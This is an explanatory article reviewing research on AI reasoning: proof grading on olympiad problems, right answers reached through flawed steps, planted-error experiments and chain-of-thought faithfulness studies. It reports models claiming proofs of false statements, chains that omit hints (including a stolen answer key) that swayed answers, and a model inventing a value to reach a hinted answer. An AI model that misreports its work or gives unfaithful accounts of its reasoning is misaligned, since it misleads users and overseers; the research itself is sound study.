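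The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. At the time, reasoning models were matching top human competitors in contests that require only numerical answers.

The graders recorded the first fault in each failed proof. Faulty logic was the most common, including steps that a model labeled trivial although the proof depended on them. Arithmetic errors were rare. The models claimed to have solved the problem nearly every time. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. In the reverse of a false positive, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions of Problem 5 but gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues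 attribute this to training that rewards one clearly marked final answer.

Proof scores have since risen steeply. *RefGrader*, a paper on automated grading, notes that by the summer of 2025 the strongest models could solve five of the six problems on that year's IMO. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 scored 98%, GPT-5.4 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena testing platform. The problems change every year, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a rise in the best score from 30% to 98%.

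Models' tendency to claim success has been more persistent. MathArena's staff took 87 statements from the abstracts of recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. Any proof of a false statement must contain an error, so a model passes only if it recognises the problem or admits it has no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

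In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) audited the reasoning of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 questions with definite answers. The questions came from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The models gave 154 right answers out of 237, and the reasoning behind 24 of these (16%) contained at least one error.

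Twenty-two of the 24 errors did not affect the argument. Eight were in lines of reasoning that the model later dropped or fixed, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to change the answer. The other two solutions, about 1% of the right answers, lacked a valid argument for their conclusion. In one, the model had to count how many values in a series are below 14, and it wrongly argued that two of them must be equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

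### How definitions, questions and graders change the rate

| Audit | Models | Questions | What counts as a flaw | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | LaMDA | Grade-school arithmetic | Reaching the answer by coincidence | 2–4% |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | School competitions and olympiads | False or unjustified steps | 38% |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | Olympiads and training problems | False or unjustified steps | 50% |
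| Sheng and colleagues | o1 | Olympiad-level inequalities | Any of four faults, including skipped steps | 87% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three models from 2026 | Very hard physics | False statements only | 16% |

The lower rate for the 2026 models is not a direct measure of progress, because the studies counted errors differently. Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error, although skipped steps were by far the most common fault in IneqMath. A model that guesses a pattern and states it correctly has made no error by the physics standard, even though it has failed to prove its answer by the standards of a mathematics contest. Yeadon and colleagues did count false statements that the model later corrected, which Mang and colleagues had told Gemini to ignore.

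The false-positive rate depends on the questions as much as on the definition. The study of miracle steps used the same readers and rules throughout, and found rates of 14% on MATH500, 41% on the AIME and 53% on the olympiad problems. Faulty questions can also distort the rate. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions closely and judged the official answer to 16 of them wrong or physically unsound. An audit that relies on such an answer key would discard sound solutions and look for flaws in solutions that reached a wrong answer.

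People often disagree about whether a solution contains an error, and more often about where the error is. In a pilot for the physics audit, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on which step had the first error. In the main audit, physicists and a pair of debating models agreed for 79% of solutions on whether there was an error. The lead author settled the disputes and set the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, so the figure of 16% depends heavily on one person's judgement.

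Model graders also make errors. In the study of miracle steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the reasoning behind 93 of the 555 right answers that people had judged sound. It accepted only 9 of the 304 that people had found flawed. If Gemini had been the only judge, the false-positive rate in this sample would have been 45% instead of 35%.

Other graders, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini, were too generous in scoring the 2025 USAMO, and o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points where the experts had given 0.9. A year later, GPT-5.4's grades matched the final scores almost exactly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 66% instead of 47%. People set those final scores after reviewing the verdicts of a jury of models, so the scores were not an independent test of the graders.

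A right answer can mislead a grader. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 was asked to grade a solution whose steps were scrambled. The model solved the problem itself, confirmed that the answer of 19 hours was right, and dismissed the disorder as "not ideal". Expert readers remain the safer choice for difficult proofs, but they are expensive. The organisers of First Proof, a test on research mathematics, paid specialists to spend two days together grading the solutions, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

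### Why models reach right answers through bad reasoning

Reading a solution can show that a step is wrong, but not where the right answer came from. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model that wrote the miracle steps already had access to the answer. To test this, they had it answer without writing any steps and used a search procedure to list its 64 most likely answers. The list included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

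Guessing cannot easily explain such high rates. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include it 6.4% of the time. In each of the four collections, the model's list contained the right answer for at least a third of the problems. The problems were not simply easy either, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on its first attempt, even when it wrote out its steps.

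Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers from its training data, but they call the link a correlation. A model could also narrow down the possible answers by recognising the type of problem. Having the right answer somewhere in a list of 64 is much weaker than knowing which one is right. If the 83% is based on the 21 miracle steps in the audit, the gap between 83% and 63% could be partly due to chance.

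Uncertainty about the answer does not seem to be the main cause of bad steps. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the correct answers in advance, which did not consistently improve the models' reasoning or their ability to spot faulty steps. Automatic measures, not human readers, scored the written reasoning.

Outcome supervision is another possible cause, because it rewards a lucky solution as much as a sound one. Uesato and colleagues compared it with step-by-step feedback on grade-school problems in 2022. Mang and colleagues tested the idea by retraining the same small model with a different reward. They had Gemini write a ten-point rubric for each training problem, with points for work such as checking conditions and linking each step to the next. They then trained a second small model to score solutions against these rubrics, and used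 its score in place of the reward for a right answer.

| Kind of flaw | After outcome training | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless slips became more common, probably because the retrained model wrote longer solutions with more places to go wrong. In one case it solved a geometry problem correctly and then miscalculated a point while double-checking the result.

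Gemini, not human readers, counted these flaws. It had also written the rubrics and supplied the scores used to train the reward model, so the small model may have learned to avoid the faults that Gemini detects. The count also left out solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric.

Gemini's errors also affect the study's largest reported gain. The share of AIME problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts passed Gemini's check rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. With so many attempts, even an accurate grader will pass some bad solutions. If 40 attempts at a problem reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and the grader has an independent 3% chance of passing each one, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%.

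The human verdicts show a smaller change. Right answers with sound reasoning rose from 251 to 304, while false positives stayed almost the same, at 152 after outcome training and 153 after rubric training. False positives therefore fell from 38% to 33% of right answers. Only the reward differed between the two training runs, so the comparison is evidence that the reward affects how a model reasons. It cannot show whether a memorised answer produced any particular miracle step.

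## Experiments that place an error in the chain

To learn how a wrong step affects the rest of a chain, researchers insert an error, let the model continue, and compare the result with what the model does after a correct step. An audit can show that a chain contains a wrong step, but not what effect that step had. Lanham and colleagues used this method in 2023 to measure faithfulness, and others have since used it to trace the error's effect on later steps.

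Models respond to a false step in three main ways: they build on it, point it out and correct it, or use the right figure without saying which one was wrong. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) give an example of each in *Fragile Thoughts*. They showed models the first part of a solution to a grade-school problem, sometimes with a false equation in it. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half. The altered solution contained 42 + 14 = 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini built on it and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, 40 − 7 = 33 became 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, recalculated it and solved the problem. Mistral Large also used 33 and got the right answer, but did not point out which figure was wrong.

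### Defending an early mistake

The first evidence came from models' own errors. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator fits two descriptions, or whether a series of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always answered yes or no before explaining why. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 = 9685.

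In a new session, Zhang and colleagues asked each model about the false claims in its own explanations, such as that 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of these claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues used the term snowballing for this pattern, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further false claims that fit it. Both models made far fewer mistakes when the prompt told them to think step by step before answering. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still included a false claim that it rejected when asked separately.

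This does not prove that the early mistake caused the later claims. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 is easier than deciding whether 9677 is prime, and a model that tended to answer "no" would reject most false claims anyway.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures snowballing in longer answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one, and this ratio rose with model size. Part of the effect arises because models know little about some topics and get many claims in a row wrong. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio was only 1.08 to 1.71. Even within one answer, neighbouring claims may concern the same obscure detail, so testing whether one error causes the next requires an experiment that controls the first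 error.

### A running sum with a rewritten history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one or more of these words and has to add their numbers to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, it is −39. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the model needs and the words supply the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

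Models did almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Keeping a running total from numbers given directly was harder, and combining all three tasks was harder still. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

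The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas the horizon formula assumes it stays constant. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn relative to the total before it. If the model's running total is wrongly 60 and the next number is 25, 85 counts as correct. The falling accuracy therefore meant the model was making new mistakes, not just carrying old ones forward.

A model's accuracy might fall over many turns because the text grows longer or because earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the model's earlier answers with answers of their own, a chosen share of which were wrong, and then measuring accuracy at turn 100. The text was equally long in every version, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

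When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but it fell less in larger models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell, even in these very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with the wrong answers in the history serving as examples of how to answer.

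Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which makes them work as reasoning models, stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. The models could avoid the errors this way because the task let them add up all the words again from the start. Reinforcement learning may also have helped, and so may the software, which deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and keeps only the answers.

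Sinha and colleagues also tried several remedies for models without this training:

- Chain-of-thought prompting did not stop accuracy from falling as the history got worse, at least in the Gemma 3 models they tested.
- An instruction to recheck the previous total in every turn helped Gemma 3 early on. But the checks used up the space for text, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The same instruction barely changed the results of Qwen3 in thinking mode, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.
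- Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably. It suits this task because the next total depends only on the last one, whereas a proof may need a result from many steps back.
- A majority vote over several answers per turn helped only slightly.

### Inheriting an error and making a new one

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) divided a similar task into parts and scored each separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a running count of the records, copy a code and add two numbers, or else report that the code had appeared before.

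Over 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong, and it made mistakes with the code or the sum in fewer than 0.5% of steps throughout. The risk of a first mistake about repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of this increase comes from the experiment's design, because only later records could repeat a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier. A single score for the whole task would have hidden these differences.

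Then Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count now went wrong in all 20 runs, while mistakes with codes and sums showed no clear increase. In a separate experiment without the irrelevant text, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own lines. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high after another 16 to 20 steps. The model had correctly added 1 each time to a wrong number, so Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count each of those later steps as correct. Later steps may therefore inherit an error, or the error may make new and unrelated mistakes more likely.

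When a program put the true count before every record as a reminder, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. In tests with the irrelevant text, the count failed over 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder, in none with it, and in 19 when neutral words of the same length replaced it. Giving the reminder only once, after the first mistake, was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received a single reminder, 8 returned to the true count for at least five steps, and 4 of those later lost it again.

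A program can easily supply the correct count for a ledger, but in most reasoning tasks nobody has the correct intermediate result. Serval also tested the irrelevant text, the false count and the reminders on only one small model. The counting was trivial, and the instructions told the model to carry the previous value forward.

### Which errors do the most damage

*Fragile Thoughts* covers 13 models, from Ministral 3B, which has three billion parameters, to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose makers do not publish the models' sizes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal altered partial solutions to GSM8K problems in five ways. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an unaltered partial solution.

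| Change to the partial solution | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| A false equation | 18.0 | 58 (Ministral 3B) |
| A result in a different unit | 8.6 | 33 (Ministral 3B) |
| A false equation credited to the problem's author, next to the correct one | 2.8 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) |
| Irrelevant remarks | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) |

False equations did the most damage, nearly all of it in small models. The four models with eight billion parameters or fewer lost between 29 and 58 points, and GPT-4o-mini lost 25. None of the other eight models lost more than 8 points.

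The change of unit leaves the quantity correct, so it is not really an error. In one problem, David needs 160 minutes to wash his windows, and the altered solution gave this as 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600, which was wrong only because the question asked for minutes. Many of the questions don't specify a unit, so the true loss in accuracy may be smaller. The abstract gives the loss as 20–30% even for the largest models, but the paper's table shows a loss of only 1 to 8 points for them.

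An error can also do harm when the model does not adopt it. In one problem, someone does 30 squats and adds 5 each day. The partial solution correctly reached 45 and was followed by a remark that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't use the 4, but it treated the daily increase as growing by 5 each day and answered 60.

### Right answers that leave the error standing

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how often each response occurs. They took chains in which a model had solved a problem correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The table shows the percentages for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

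| Test | Right answer, no mention of the error | Right answer, open correction | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

On GSM8K, the model usually reached the right answer without commenting on the false step. An auditor would count each of these chains as a false positive, because the answer is right but the reasoning contains an error. These problems are easy enough for the model to solve again from the question alone. On harder problems it depends more on its written steps, so an error in them leads to a wrong answer more often.

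The tests also used different kinds of errors, with altered numbers or operations in the GSM8K chains and false statements in the others. To rule this out as the explanation, Jia and Mu also altered numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of the answers were wrong. Errors a quarter of the way through a chain led to wrong answers more often (33.5%) than errors three-quarters of the way through (22.5%), partly because the later errors had fewer steps left to affect.

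The split between the first two columns of the table is uncertain. A model sorted the responses, and it classified between 4% and 89% of the right answers as silent about the error, depending on its instructions. Two people read 500 responses and found that the model, under its original instructions, had labeled too many as open corrections, so the silent share is probably higher than the table shows. The last column is more reliable, except on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample from that benchmark, 44% of the answers were wrong according to the automatic labels, but 24% were wrong according to the human readers. The labels differed mainly because the scoring program had rejected some right answers.

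A small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains gave wrong answers after 3–17% of the planted errors, depending on the test, compared with 12–66% for Llama 3.1 8B. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, likewise found that reasoning models usually recover from disruptions to their own chains, and that larger models recover more often. After some disruptions, recovery more than tripled the length of the chain. Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased a model's chain, the model expressed less doubt and its accuracy fell.

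### The same error in the model's output and the user's message

A model that fails to correct an error may not know better, or it may know better and carry on regardless. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by presenting the same error in two places. In one version the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other the user asks only the question, and the model's own reply already begins with the answer 3. Tsui then compared how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

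blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On grade-school problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% of the time when it was in its own output. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 33%. The average blind spot for 14 openly available models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The next table gives these models' average accuracy in percent. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

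| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's output | Error in the model's output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K with planted errors | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics with errors from real model solutions | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The models could correct many errors that they left alone in their own output. Part of this gap may arise because a model has to reply to a user's message, whereas its own output may already look finished. In the 1 + 1 example, the model just stopped. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Adding "Wait" makes the model continue, but it also hints that something is wrong. The practical value of adding it depends on how often it leads a model to abandon a correct answer.

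Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The usual training collections consist largely of polished answers, and most of their examples contain no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

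### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

Reasoning models are less robust when the error comes as a complete solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them a problem with either a failed attempt by another model or an earlier attempt of their own, and told them to check the attempt before solving the problem. On 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 52% without an attempt to 19% with one. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%, but with only 13 problems, these small losses could be due to chance. On some other tests, these two models lost no accuracy.

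In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of these puzzles without a draft and 43% with a wrong one. Models from the same family ignored every wrong total in the running-sum task, where they could bypass their earlier answers, but here the instructions made the model read the wrong solution closely. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of the solutions and found that attempts made with the wrong draft resembled it more than attempts made without it did.

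Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. Some models recovered once they had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did with no draft. If a system rejects a step and asks for a new version while the rejected one is still in view, the new version is not independent of it and may contain a similar mistake, so it may be safer to delete the rejected version first.

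### How planted errors differ from natural ones

If two chains differ in only one step and the answers after the altered step are worse, that step caused the difference. An audit cannot establish this, because a wrong step and a wrong answer may both come from the same misunderstanding. But such an experiment measures only the effect of errors the researcher chose, not how often models make those errors or how often they would correct their own.

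A planted error is usually one the model would not have made. Jia and Mu used only problems the model had already solved, so it could do the step correctly and had a good chance of noticing the change. When a model misreads a problem, it is likely to misread it again on a second look, and its later steps will fit the misreading. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined a small reasoning model's failed attempts at competition problems and found that errors often came early and spread through steps that were consistent with one another. The text around a planted error such as 40 − 7 = 89 does not support it in this way.

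Tsui's results suggest that asking a model to look again helps much less with its natural errors than with planted ones. Tsui took errors that three small models had left uncorrected in their own solutions and moved them into the user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test, compared with averages of 62% to 91% for planted errors in the main experiment. The two experiments used different models and problems, so these ranges are not directly comparable.

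Planted errors can also exaggerate the danger, because a competent model would rarely produce a history in which all 100 answers are wrong. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three tests of AI agents, where the errors arose naturally. They judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled it, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. But without a matching run free of the first mistake, nobody can tell whether it caused the later ones.

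A model's internal activity may also reflect naturally occurring errors that its text does not reveal. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on this activity. Given one correct and one incorrect chain, it ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier given only the text. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for right ones. The internal classifier already reached 79% after the first step, so it may partly be detecting hard problems rather than wrong steps. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to correct the errors.

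## Experiments on whether the written chain shows how the answer was reached

In many of the planted-error experiments, a model reached the right answer even though its chain contained a false step. In those cases, the answer must have come at least partly from something other than the written steps. Nobody has a full record of a model's internal reasoning to compare with its chain, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, with two kinds of experiment.

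In the cue design, researchers add a hint to the question that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer and its chain never mentions the hint, the chain has left out a cause of the answer. In the intervention design, researchers leave the question alone and change the chain by cutting it short, inserting an error, rewording it or replacing it with dots. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the part they changed.

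### Hints that the chain leaves out

Turpin and colleagues used the cue design in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains never mentioned the order of the options and gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked, even when it was wrong.

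A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic of this test. If a question can affect the answer only through the chain, two prompts that lead to much the same chain should lead to the same answer. Turpin and colleagues compared prompts that differed in a cue and found different answers but no mention of the cue in the chains. However, the chains were not identical, and a cue can bias the argument in a chain without being mentioned there. The biased argument can then produce the answer.

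Chen and colleagues tried the design on reasoning models in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their main result as Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledging hints that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain why it was left out. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised acknowledgement rates only modestly before they levelled off. When such training led a model to exploit hints more often, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

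Reasoning models may still mention hints more often than ordinary ones. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, only 7%.

### Changing the chain instead of the question

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the intervention design on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They collected 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. A typical chain had four sentences. In one experiment they gave the model none of the chain, then its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, and asked for the answer each time. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the tested model continued the chain from there.

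They summarized each experiment with a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means the answer never changed and a higher score means it changed more often. The table gives the scores for five of the tests, along with the model's accuracy in percent.

| Test | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
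| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On AQuA, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On the three science tests, it did so less than 10% of the time, so most of those chains justified an answer the model would have given anyway. The LogiQA answers depended on the chain more than most, but using it raised accuracy by only one point.

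One AQuA question shows how the multiple-choice format can distort the measurement. In the question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplies the two figures and correctly gets 7.2%. The altered chain uses 20% instead of 24% and gets 6%, which is not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is closer. If the model had picked 7.2%, the experiment would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the altered chain to 6%.

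Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the chain in ways that a reader cannot see. Dots in place of the chain did not improve accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had already found with LaMDA. But models can learn to use such filler. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens let specially trained models solve problems they had failed before. Rewording the chain left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the model was not storing information in its choice of words. Rewording did lower accuracy for the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues later tested.

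On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models depended less on their chains, and every model depended less on them when the sums were easier. A model that can already answer a question has less need of written steps, so the score may partly measure ability, which makes it hard to interpret. The title of a replication with other models, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, reflects this objection. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) extends the four interventions to different languages and argues that faithfulness is higher in languages with fewer training resources. Some of its estimates change sign without the Aya and Llama models.

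Intervening on the chain is inconclusive whether or not the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues point out that a model may reach an answer early and still write an accurate account of its reasons, so an unchanged answer does not prove the chain inaccurate. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited chain may be text the model would never write, and the answer may change for that reason alone.

### Unfaithful chains without a planted hint

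Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful chains in response to ordinary questions. They asked models comparison questions, such as whether one river is longer than another, and separately asked each question with the two items swapped. Models sometimes answered yes to both versions and gave a plausible argument each time. The two answers cannot both be right, and if a model does this regularly, the wording of the question is probably influencing its answers, although neither argument mentions the wording.

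They also found illogical shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. The model made a nonsensical simplification or leap, then gave the correct solution with no mention of the gap. These shortcuts resemble the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found in their audit.

The evidence on silently corrected errors is weaker than some accounts suggest. Barez and colleagues give the example of a chain that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in a later line without comment. They cite Arcuschin and colleagues for the claim that such errors are frequent in multi-step mathematics. But Arcuschin and colleagues describe their search in an appendix headed "Negative Results", and report finding such corrections only where the model had probably seen the problem in its training data. Jia and Mu observed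 many silent corrections, but these followed errors that they had planted.

Studies of a network's internal activity can provide more direct evidence. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined an estimate from something like a lookup table with a separate calculation. When asked how it had found the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools. In another case, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it.

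### The same hints, judged by different graders

Young's *Lie to Me* applies the cue design to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. It uses 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model first answered each question without a hint, then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young kept the cases in which the model switched to that option and had graders look for an acknowledgement of the hint in the chain.

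One grading method searched for telltale phrases and, if it found none, used a vote among three models. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. The table shows the percentage of chains each method accepted as faithful.

| Hint | Answers that switched | Phrases, then three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
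| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Data tags around the question give B as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The grading program expects B | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| B comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced only 186 switches. By Claude's count, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

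Some of the switches may have been unrelated to the hint, since any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer. The 186 switches after the options were reordered were 3% of the runs with that hint. If accidental switches were that common under every hint, they would make up 29% of the switches for the earlier-conversation hint but only 6% of those for the stolen answer key. The low rate of acknowledgement for the earlier-conversation hint could therefore partly reflect how rarely that hint worked.

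*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, examines the disagreement between the graders. On the same 10,276 cases, the phrase search alone classified 74.4% of the chains as faithful, the phrase search combined with the three models 82.6%, and Claude 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by hint implies about 82%. For the professor hint, Claude classified 883 chains as unfaithful that the combined method had classified as faithful, and the reverse happened for only 2.

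The graders applied different standards. If a chain notes that the professor favours B, then works through the question and arrives at B, the phrase search accepts it because it mentions the hint. A stricter grader may reject it because it contains no statement that the professor's opinion affected the answer. This difference can reverse the order in which models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by the combined method, at 98.9%, and seventh by Claude's judgement, at 68.3%. Young compared the graders only with one another and not with human labels, so the study cannot show which was more accurate.

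### What the chain mentions and the answer omits

A reasoning model writes its chain separately from its answer, and many users read only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both parts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared only in the chain in 55.4% of cases, in both parts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its chains and in none of its answers.

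These figures give only a rough idea of how much the answers leave out. The search terms included "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", which also occur in ordinary reasoning. Chains typically run to thousands of tokens, so they are much more likely than short answers to contain one of these words by chance. It is still striking that some models' answers almost never mention hints, so a reader of those answers would not learn that a hint was involved.

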